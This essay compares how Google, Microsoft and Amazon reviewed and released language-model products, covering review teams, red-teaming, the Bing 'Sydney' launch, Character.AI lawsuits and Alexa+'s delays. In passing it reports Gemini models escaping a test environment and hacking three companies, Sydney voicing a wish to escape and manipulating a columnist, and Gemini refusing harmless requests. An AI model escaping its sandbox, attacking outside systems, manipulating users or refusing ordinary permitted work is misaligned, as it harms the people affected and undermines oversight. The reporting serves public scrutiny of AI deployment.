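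Google kept reviewing its AI projects. In early 2024 the news site OODA Loop, quoting a report by Wired, described a Google team called Responsible Innovation that checked projects against the company's AI principles. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in the previous year, including one of Bard. Its review of Bard came before the public release but did not prevent the telescope mistake. Google split up the team soon after its founder stopped leading it.

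Google's next public failure came partly from an attempt to be careful. In February 2024 Gemini, the successor to Bard, drew German soldiers from the Second World War as Black and Asian people, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google had not tested its safeguard against one kind of bias well enough on historical subjects, and a few dozen well-chosen requests might have caught the problem before release. Google restored the feature for paying users about six months later.

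By late 2025 Google looked more confident. Fortune (2025) contrasted the wide release of Gemini 3 that November with the tentative debut of the first Gemini model two years earlier.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google said that the March version was experimental and that a model card would come with general availability. The public could already use that version, so the difference between an experiment and a release was mostly in the label.

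*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accuses Google of breaking promises that it and other developers had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same complaint. Google replied that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It also confirmed to Time that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release.

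The signatories had a good point about openness. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to be transparent about how they assess their models and what part outsiders play, and for three weeks the public had no such account of a leading model. But the commitments set no deadline for a model card, so whether Google broke them is open to interpretation. Google's habits had also changed a lot since 2020, when it published a detailed paper about a chatbot but didn't let anyone use it.

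### How Google reviews launches now

According to its February 2026 progress report, Google reviews models in DeepMind's Launch Review forum and reviews the applications built on them separately. This division suits a company that puts one model into many products, because the reviewers of a search feature don't have to repeat the model's biological weapons tests and the model's reviewers don't have to foresee everything that somebody might build with it. But if a fault appears only when a model and a product are combined, each group of reviewers may think the other is responsible for it.

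The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, sits above these. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The council advises on long-term risks and opportunities but does not decide on individual launches.

For the most dangerous abilities, Google sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. They cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons and, more recently, harmful manipulation of users. These levels are closer to go/no-go criteria than the 2018 principles were, because staff can test a model against them. With Gemini 3, Google addressed part of the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave the AI Security Institute early access, obtained assessments from independent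 firms including Apollo Research and, at launch, published its reasons for judging the model safe.

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 by Google's count, or about seven a week. Its members improvise attacks on text, image, audio and video systems to find dangers that standard tests miss, while automated attacks broaden the coverage. A separate team tests new kinds of product, such as agents that act on a user's behalf, partly in a simulated internet where mistakes cannot hurt anyone. The number of exercises shows how much effort Google makes, but judging whether its reviews are too strict or too lax would require knowing how many launches they stopped or postponed and how similar products did elsewhere.

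Google has changed where its testers sit in the company more than once. The Responsible Innovation team belonged to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. In April 2024 Google moved other responsibility researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email and message-board discussions, reported that Google was about to move DeepMind's responsibility team of roughly 90 people to global affairs. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) identifies Woo's article as the original report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

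The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises Woo's report, some members feared losing independence and seeing less of what the Gemini developers were doing. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said the change would bring its responsibility teams closer together and strengthen their influence on safety.

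Leaving DeepMind could have made the team more independent, since testers may find it easier to object when they don't report to the people trying to launch a model. But the team moved to the division that defends Google before governments, where an alarming test result is also a public relations problem, and this makes greater independence less plausible. The loss of access may matter more, since Google itself argued in 2024 that responsibility staff should sit near the models. One way to judge the move is to check whether the team still gets new models as early as before and whether the Launch Review forum still hears from it directly.

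### Whether the late start lasted

Google recovered from its late start. Gemini 3 beat its rivals at the end of 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026).

Google then fell behind again, for a different reason. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had missed three release dates by August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed a failure to prioritise coding, the skill behind many of the year's most successful AI products. A company spokesperson acknowledged that Google needed to improve at coding. By then, Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

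This was mostly a development delay, since the engineers and the company agreed on the weakness and smaller Gemini models kept coming out on schedule. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If so, the old business slowed the company by influencing what its researchers worked on, not by stopping a finished product. Christensen and Bower's account of firms that follow their existing customers predicts something similar.

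Pichai reorganised DeepMind that month. Hassabis became its chairman, Dean left the company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes a message in which Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work." Some staff complained that DeepMind was losing its remaining independence, while Google said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and freedom in research.

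Google eventually moved on from Gemini 3.5 Pro and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a new version of the index with 59 points, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third with 61 points, a score that would have led in October. Google had gone from well behind to the front group in under three months. A delay of a few months can therefore set a company back at the time but make little difference a year later, at least if the company has Google's money and chips.

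Most users had to wait for access to Argon and Carbon. Google first gave Argon to selected cybersecurity defenders while it strengthened protections against misuse, hidden malicious instructions and the model acting on its own. It also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Google had new reasons to be careful, because the Wall Street Journal had reported in September that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies, as Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* notes. Argon's wider release followed on 13 October, thirteen days after the announcement. Carbon also began with limited access, and Google promised broad access "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini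 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*.

This is close to the limited release that Meena's team asked for in 2020. Argon was much more capable than Meena and much more dangerous if misused, yet its limited stage lasted less than two weeks. Since Google can run such a trial now, it could probably have run a simpler one in 2020, although it has had years of practice since.

### Character.AI, which released what Google would not

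De Freitas and Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, opened its service in 2022. Users can create and talk to chatbots that play famous figures such as Socrates or stock types such as a psychologist. Shazeer said of the decision to leave Google, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," and for a while he was right. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and it grew to about 20 million monthly users.

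Google hired both founders back in August 2024 and licensed the company's technology, at a cost the Wall Street Journal put at about $2.7 billion. Shazeer, who had helped build the chatbot that Google did not release in 2020, became one of the leaders of Gemini. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, less than two years after his return.

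In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself that February after months of intense conversation with one of the service's characters. Other families brought similar cases. In November 2025, three years after launch, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided how far the chatbot was to blame. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) reported the bankruptcy. That December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of the 2023 valuation, subject to court approval.

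The same two researchers built similar technology at a company with fewer obstacles, and the result was lawsuits over children's deaths and then bankruptcy. This shows that Google's reviewers had reason to worry, though it does not prove that Google was right to hold its chatbot back. A persuasive chatbot could do serious harm, and a small company could release one widely before it had worked out how to protect the youngest users.

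But Character.AI's product differed from the one Google had refused to release. De Freitas and Shazeer had asked Google to give researchers access to its chatbot, demonstrate it publicly and add it to Google Assistant. Their start-up offered companions and role-play, which encourage long and emotional conversations, and many of its users were teenagers. Google could have released LaMDA to adults to answer questions, which would have carried quite different risks. The bankruptcy is weaker evidence still, because the lawsuits were only one of the company's difficulties, and a company can also fail because its founders leave or larger rivals offer similar chatbots.

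The harm also differed from the one Google gave as its reason for holding Meena back. Its leaders cited safety and fairness, and people were thinking of chatbots like Tay that produce hateful text. Garcia's son had been using Character.AI for about ten months, and the danger she described was his attachment to a character. Reviewers reading samples of Meena's replies in 2020, or even a two-week trial, might well have missed that. If Google avoided such a case by refusing to release Meena, it was partly lucky. A long, limited release to adult researchers would have put no children at risk and given Google some chance of learning how people behave after months with a chatbot that seems to know them.

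## Microsoft: a large company that released early

Microsoft's early release suggests that size alone does not make companies slow. The company was one of the largest in the world, with a famous name to protect, and an earlier chatbot had embarrassed it. Yet it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023 (Udayavani, *India among top three markets for ChatGPT integrated AI-powered Bing preview*, 2023). Only a limited number of users could try it at first, but they had access six weeks before Google opened Bard to the public.

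### From Tay to a joint safety board

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released the chatbot Tay in March 2016. Tay was soon posting racial slurs and calling feminism a cancer, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that the company's head of research apologised two days after the release for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

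In 2018 Microsoft formed a red team for AI, and in 2022 it published a 27-page standard for applying its AI principles across its products. A Responsible AI Council dealt with the hardest questions. In 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, chaired the council. Scott had done more than anyone else at Microsoft to bring about its partnership with OpenAI, so he had a reason to want products that used OpenAI's models.

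Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft described how it worked in a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that reached one before its first release or its use in a product. Staff gave the board a file on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, with results from red-teaming and sometimes from outside evaluators. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, where it could also test the filters. Microsoft told the British government that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

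So a model on its way into Bing needed two approvals, which should have made Microsoft stricter than a company with one. It is hard to judge how strict the board was, because Microsoft's paper doesn't give the board's thresholds, name its members or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed. There is some evidence that the board could withhold approval. In late 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but one director later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey. However, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down, in a New York Times report of June 2024 that the NZ Herald republished.

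### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft's chatbot took longer to develop than it appeared to. The company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Microsoft therefore took more than two years to release a public chatbot, only a little less than the three years between Google's presentation of Meena and its announcement of Bard. During that time, Microsoft let ordinary people in some countries use its prototypes. Google did not do this until August 2022, and then only in a limited form.

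A trial of this kind is useful only if someone reads the results. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was "misbehaving" and had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to understand and asked whether it was a Bing issue. In an exchange dated 5 December, the chatbot insisted that Elon Musk did not own Twitter and accused the user who corrected it of spreading disinformation. Futurism could not verify the transcripts, but they closely resemble conversations that reporters had with the chatbot after its launch.

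Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, said that month that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. An outsider, Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic, drew attention to the November post, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

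According to a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, summarised in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI's staff also urged Microsoft to go slowly in putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. The report came out after the warning had proved right, when people are more likely to recall having given one. OpenAI's own chatbot also competed with Bing's, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a later launch.

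Before the preview, experts from Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model together, and other teams then attacked the chatbot itself in several rounds. Some testers looked for harm that might arise from normal use. Engineers measured how often the chatbot produced harmful or unsupported text, and added content filters, standing instructions and links to sources.

None of that prevented the chatbot's conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, in the week after launch. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape from the search engine, declared its love for Roose and told him that he was not happily married. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of exchanges per session, since long conversations tended to drift.

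Windows Central notes that the complaints from India were already about behaviour after long conversations. Capping conversation length needs no retraining, so Microsoft could have launched on the same day with a cap in place. The review failed because a warning on a public forum never reached the people who could act on it. A third or fourth reviewer would have helped only if they had read the forum.

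It is less clear whether the launch was a false approval. The chatbot upset some users and embarrassed Microsoft, but the company could quickly correct the worst problems and keep the preview open. By April, Microsoft counted India among the preview's three largest markets. The decision to launch was defensible, though Microsoft should have had the cap in place from the start.

### Which model did Microsoft test in India?

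The more serious accusation is that Microsoft went around the safety board before the launch. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that an OpenAI employee took Tasha McCauley, one of the company's directors, aside after a meeting in December 2022 and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the directors. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that it was "kind of completely ignored". In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes the passage and takes the model to be an early GPT-4. He adds that the episode had a permanent effect, because the idea of Sydney entered the text used to train later models.

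Microsoft has publicly given a different account. In February 2023 it described Sydney as an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models". In 2024 Kokotajlo said that he had been told of an unapproved test in India, and that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of it. In response, Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

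The word "predecessor" is odd because Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. The board may just have changed its name or membership, but it is still unclear who approved the Bing chatbot.

Testimony since then supports the accusation. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was a huge risk, but she thought the companies should get used to following their procedures before models became more powerful. Hagey's book also describes an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.

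Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft confirmed the GPT-4 test after the New Yorker's article appeared. A confirmation would settle whether the test took place, but Madhyamam quotes no statement and names no official. The other accounts all come from people connected with OpenAI, who may have heard the story from one another, so the four accounts can't be treated as independent.

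The tests in India lasted about two years, so both sides could be partly right. Microsoft could have started with its own older models and then given some users GPT-4 in late 2022. In that case, its February 2023 statement would be true but incomplete, and Shaw's denial would be wrong. This is the most likely explanation on present evidence. Either a dated record of which model answered those users or the board's minutes would settle the question.

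If Shaw is right, the board had no OpenAI model to review in India, but if Campbell is right, Microsoft skipped the main joint control on its most powerful model and faced no consequences. In that case, part of Microsoft's speed would have come from ignoring a review, and its published description of the process would be a poor guide to how long approval took.

### Why Microsoft could move fast

Microsoft did not have to train the model itself. Nadella, its chief executive, testified in the Musk case that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI. Meanwhile, Google was dividing its computing power between two labs of its own.

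Microsoft avoided much of the development delay by buying the model. In principle, OpenAI also had to approve the release, because it shared the safety board with Microsoft. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computers, so it was in a weak position to insist on anything, and Microsoft did not postpone the launch despite OpenAI's reported warning.

Microsoft doesn't always offer a supplier's model to its customers quickly. In July 2025 it was preparing to offer Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, on Azure, its cloud computing service. The Grok chatbot had just publicly praised Hitler. Microsoft usually offered OpenAI's models widely soon after they came out, but it put Grok 4 through extensive internal safety checks and set no release date, according to TechStory. This was an approval delay, since xAI had already released the model. It also suggests that Microsoft had not become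 careless in general, and that its reviewers could hold up a product when the danger was obvious and the company had no great stake in the product's success.

Microsoft also had much less to lose in search. In Arrow's terms, it had little existing profit for a chatbot to replace, and any user who left Google for Bing was a gain. The two companies were alike in many other ways, so if fear of harming a famous name were enough to delay a chatbot, Microsoft should have waited too, particularly after Tay. But fewer people relied on its search engine than on Google's, which supports the view that Google's caution came partly from the value of its search business. The comparison can't show whether Google worried more about its users' trust or its advertising, because Microsoft had less of both at stake in search.

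The evidence that Nadella backed the project is strong, though most of it concerns the investment in OpenAI. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had put Microsoft's software on its early personal computers, and Microsoft, then a small supplier, later outgrew it. In January 2023 Smith sent Microsoft's directors a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

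By the time of the launch, the chief executive, the president and the chief technology officer all had reason to want to release OpenAI's technology to the public, and two of them chaired the council that dealt with difficult safety questions. This evidence does not show that Nadella overruled a reviewer who wanted to wait, but a manager with doubts would have had nobody more senior to take them to. At Google, by contrast, the chief executive would not promise De Freitas and Shazeer a release.

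### What the early start was worth

Eight months after the launch, Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to Fortune (2023), he denied that AI had dramatically shifted Bing's market share and said that even the downloads of its app were "not … something you write home about". He had some reason to play the chatbot down, because Google was arguing that programs like ChatGPT had made the search market more competitive, but chief executives rarely disparage their own products under oath when those products are doing well.

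Microsoft later used the name Copilot for its assistants. In February 2026 the Copilot app had about 6 million daily users, compared with 82 million for Google's Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. Google had released later than Microsoft but had almost 14 times as many daily users. TechRadar's *Microsoft is mixing up its Copilot AI leadership* puts Anthropic's Claude at 9 million. These figures leave out people who use Copilot inside Word or Excel, but only about 3% of Office subscribers reportedly had the paid version.

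In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for models to improve it. "At the time, that was heresy," he later told The Information, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nadella told managers that the connections between Copilot and email "don't really work" and questioned engineers in weekly meetings, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*.

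His backing could speed up a decision to launch, but it could not make a language model work smoothly with software Microsoft had been building for decades. Henderson and Clark's theory predicts this kind of difficulty when an established company connects a new component to old products.

In March 2026 Microsoft merged its separate Copilot teams for consumers and businesses under Jacob Andreou, who reported to Nadella. Mustafa Suleyman, who had overseen the consumer version, moved to building models. By October Lamanna was running both Office and Copilot. Copilot by then used models from several companies.

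Microsoft had a clear reason to want its own models. OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of Microsoft's contracted future revenue, according to iTnews' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams*. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but in 2026 the companies made it non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

Microsoft was late with its own models, though. It presented the first large models in its MAI series in August 2025, and they fell short of its rivals' models. Nadella's one-way door helps explain both the early product and the late models, because the computing power used to produce GPT-4 for Bing was not available to Microsoft's own researchers.

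Microsoft then released models quickly. In June 2026 it launched seven, including MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that people preferred to Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests, according to РБК-Україна's *Microsoft кинула виклик конкурентам* (in Ukrainian). A version adapted for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in accuracy and ran ten times faster. In November Microsoft announced seven more, including a coding model for its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, and a cybersecurity model, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises value for money in its title. The strongest public models still came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

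Now that Microsoft trains its own models, it also can no longer leave the first round of safety work to a supplier. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls for staff to watch for early signs of dangerous abilities, assess a model more deeply, add safeguards and then decide on release. The framework sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The thresholds are public, unlike those of the joint board described in Microsoft's 2023 paper.

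Microsoft's enormous profit from moving early came from its investment in OpenAI. People Matters reported that after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. That is about ten times what Microsoft had invested. It first invested in 2019, more than three years before the new Bing, and most of the stake's value depends on ChatGPT's success. Microsoft would probably hold much the same stake if it had delayed the Bing chatbot by another six months to fix it.

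## Amazon: the long rebuild of Alexa

Microsoft avoided much of the development delay on its Bing chatbot by using a partner's model. Amazon also had a partner, Anthropic, in which it had invested billions of dollars, and it had sold half a billion devices with its voice assistant, Alexa. It demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a large language model in September 2023 but did not make the finished product available to everyone in the United States until February 2026.

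### From the demonstration to Alexa+

Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 with the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. At the 2023 demonstration, David Limp, then head of devices, said "Alexa, let's chat", and the assistant talked cheerfully about his favourite football team and wrote a message to friends. Amazon promised American customers a free preview "soon". Rohit Prasad, Alexa's former head scientist, told VentureBeat that the model already worked with "thousands and thousands" of devices and services. Amazon was more careful in its written announcement, which said that the model would be connected to them and described reliable control of outside services as one of the unsolved challenges with language models.

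In June 2024 Amazon had still not released the chat feature widely and was testing it on small groups of customers. That September, a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2024) gave October as the expected release date. Internal documents that Jason Del Rey obtained for *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (2024) mention at least three target dates that year just for announcing the product, the last of them 14 November. Amazon missed them all and unveiled the new assistant, Alexa+, on 26 February 2025 (Day and Gurman, *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*, 2025).

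Amazon then released Alexa+ in stages over almost a year in the United States. The staged release ended there on 4 February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026). Alexa+ is included in Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, and costs $19.99 a month for everyone else. Canada moved to full release on 11 June, according to Quintet's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026). Amazon's *Alexa+* (2026) lists eleven more countries, all still in early access. Japan joined last, on 29 October, and Amazon plans to add more than ten others in 2027.

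### Commands and conversation

The original Alexa was a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. It answered questions by searching a fixed set of facts, a method that came from Evi, a British start-up Amazon bought in 2012. Comedy writers wrote its jokes. Such a system handles unforeseen sentences poorly but responds to a familiar command the same way every time.

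A language model handles unforeseen sentences well but is much less consistent, because it chooses its words by probability and can answer the same request in different ways. This does little harm in conversation, but to switch on a lamp, the assistant has to send the lamp's software an exact instruction (an API call) that names the right device and action. In *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024), a former manager who worked on Alexa's smart-home features said that even the newest OpenAI and Google models of the time struggled with this. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, Alexa's researchers did not know whether a language model could turn a request such as "I can't see, turn it all on" into the right API calls.

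Small error rates matter a great deal for Alexa. If each API call works 99% of the time, a request that needs five calls in a row fails about 5% of the time. Amazon reported tens of millions of Alexa interactions an hour. Even if only 10 million of them needed a single call each, 100,000 would fail every hour. Many of the customers affected would have set timers and switched on lights without trouble for years.

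The new model was also slow. Early versions that used Amazon's own software sometimes took six or seven seconds to reply, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. That is too long to wait for a light to turn on, though a user may accept it from a chatbot drafting an email.

Amazon could have kept the old system for commands and used the new one for conversation. One manager came to think that Alexa would need both for a while, but he said other managers didn't want to consider this. When Amazon laid him off in November 2023, the instruction was still to "burn the bridge" with the old model. In January 2025, the new models still had to work with the old systems, and the software to translate between them was a big obstacle, according to *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by The Irish Times.

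For Alexa+, Amazon built a new system for making API calls, including several in a row, and a router that sends each request to the model best suited to it. These models include Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, said in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that there were more than 70 in total.

### Many divisions, one model

Alexa had about 10,000 employees before its latest round of layoffs, according to Goldman. Amazon organised them into divisions such as Home, Music, Entertainment and Shopping, each with hundreds of staff and its own vice president. After ChatGPT appeared, every division had to build features on a single language model supplied by a central team, and each feature had to meet an accuracy benchmark.

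Each division therefore wanted to fine-tune the model on its own examples. The Home team would train it to control lights and thermostats. The Music team would train the same model on requests to play Rihanna, then Tupac, then pause for half an hour and play DMX. This second round changed some of the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the music examples contained nothing to correct the model when it got worse at controlling thermostats. Researchers call this loss of earlier training catastrophic forgetting. A scientist from the Home division said finding the right balance for 12 divisions was "almost a lottery".

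A new version of the model is unlikely to meet every division's benchmark, even if the divisions don't interfere with one another. If each version has a 90% chance of meeting any one division's benchmark, and the results are independent, it meets all 12 only 28% of the time. Interference lowers the odds further, because a change that raises one division's score may lower another's.

A central team can get round the problem by mixing every division's examples into one round of training, or by leaving the model unchanged and giving it written instructions for each task. The scientist said that researchers now recognise that instructions may work better, but that Alexa had lost many months before they did. Using many models, each tuned for a different job, also avoids some of the conflict, although Rausch did not give that as the reason for having 70.

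Henderson and Clark's theory of product architecture fits this episode closely. Separate divisions suited the old Alexa because a new rule for music seldom affected lighting controls. The shared model connected the divisions' work, but each kept its own managers and goals. One former product manager compared the organisation to a mafia, in which staff agreed with their bosses to survive the next layoffs.

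### What held Alexa up

Former employees also thought the model itself was weak. The model in the 2023 demonstration had 100 billion parameters, and a scientist who had worked on it said it was still the same size in 2024. Amazon had trained it on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta had trained Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion. That is about 30 tokens per parameter for Alexa's model and 214 for Llama 3. Amazon had also collected only about a million fine-tuning examples, half of them high-quality, compared with Meta's 10 million.

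Even with half a billion Alexa devices, Amazon had few real conversations to train on, because customers gave Alexa short commands. Its staff had to generate artificial conversations.

An Amazon spokesperson told Goldman that the former scientists' information was dated, though many of them had left within the previous six months. She said Amazon had hundreds of thousands of graphics processors and other AI chips. She also denied that privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Claude, but would not give evidence of how the new Alexa used it. Later reporting partly supports her denial. Within three months, Reuters' sources said Claude would be the new Alexa's main model, so any ban had ended by then.

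The statements about chips may both be true, because a company can own many chips and still give one team too few good ones. Two of Goldman's sources said that the Alexa team lacked the latest Nvidia chips, and one said that it mostly had A100s instead of the more powerful H100s. A delay caused by a chip shortage, or by giving cloud products priority, would be a development delay. Amazon announced Bedrock, a service for building AI applications in its cloud, in April 2023 and opened it to all customers that September, the month of the Alexa demonstration. The cloud business earns much of Amazon's profit, while Alexa reportedly loses billions of dollars a year. The spokesperson denied that Amazon Q, an assistant for the cloud's business customers, had a higher priority than Alexa.

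Alexa was losing money, so fear of harming an existing business is also an unlikely explanation for the long rebuild. A new version had little profit to displace, and senior managers hoped that a paid one would finally bring in significant revenue.

The strongest evidence of an approval delay is a former employee's statement that the model in the demonstration "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria". A review may have stopped the release, but the leaked documents suggest that the delay came from development. In November 2024 people who had tried the new Alexa rated their satisfaction at 4.57 out of 7, against Amazon's target of 5.5, and a memo called the slow responses "a critical issue". This was at least two months after the reported switch to Claude, so a better model had evidently not been enough to fix these problems. According to the documents, the new Alexa was also expected to launch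 with just over 300 add-on apps, called skills, compared with about 100,000 for the old version.

Prasad told the Financial Times in January 2025 that hallucinations "have to be close to zero". That standard may have been too high, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without getting anywhere near it. But the companies that had quickly released unreliable chatbots were mostly not using them to control people's homes, and a false statement in a chat window is easier to ignore than a doorbell or thermostat that stops working. One Amazon employee said that Apple and Google were also releasing their assistants "slowly and incrementally" because of reliability, and Apple's Siri ran into similar trouble.

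The case that approval caused the delay is stronger for the chat feature alone. It had a separate trigger phrase, so Amazon could perhaps have offered it to volunteers across the country while the old Alexa kept handling tasks such as setting timers. A former manager said it was very hard to make the model safe enough and to test every aspect of it. A former senior member of the Alexa team worried that invented answers, repeated many times a day at Amazon's scale, would damage the brand. Google's leaders had given a similar reason for holding back their chatbot.

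Most of the pressure inside Amazon, however, was to launch. Executives pushed for a release while engineers said the product wasn't ready, the reverse of Google, where engineers wanted to release a chatbot and executives refused. One Amazon researcher said managers gave researchers deadlines of two days or a week for work that could not be done in that time. An employee told Del Rey in late 2024 that executives might feel pressed to release the new Alexa too early. If a release committee had been the main obstacle, executives this eager could have overruled it.

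The need for permission did slow the work at an earlier stage. Mihail Eric, a research scientist who joined Alexa in early 2019, described the problem in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* (2024). His team waited weeks for access to internal data because of rules protecting customers' privacy. The team also found that Amazon's labelling staff had been marking thousands of examples wrongly every day for months. To correct the labelling scheme, the team needed a product manager and that person's manager to agree, and then a formal change request to be approved, which would have taken months in all. The product manager had nothing to gain from the correction, so the team gave up.

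These were development delays, since nobody was asking to release anything. Hiring more engineers would not have shortened them, because Amazon needed to change who could approve routine work. Eric also says that senior leaders judged an early chatbot project by a single score that had no scientific basis and was almost impossible to achieve. Amazon eventually ended the project. This case is closer to an approval delay, because the leaders chose the standard.

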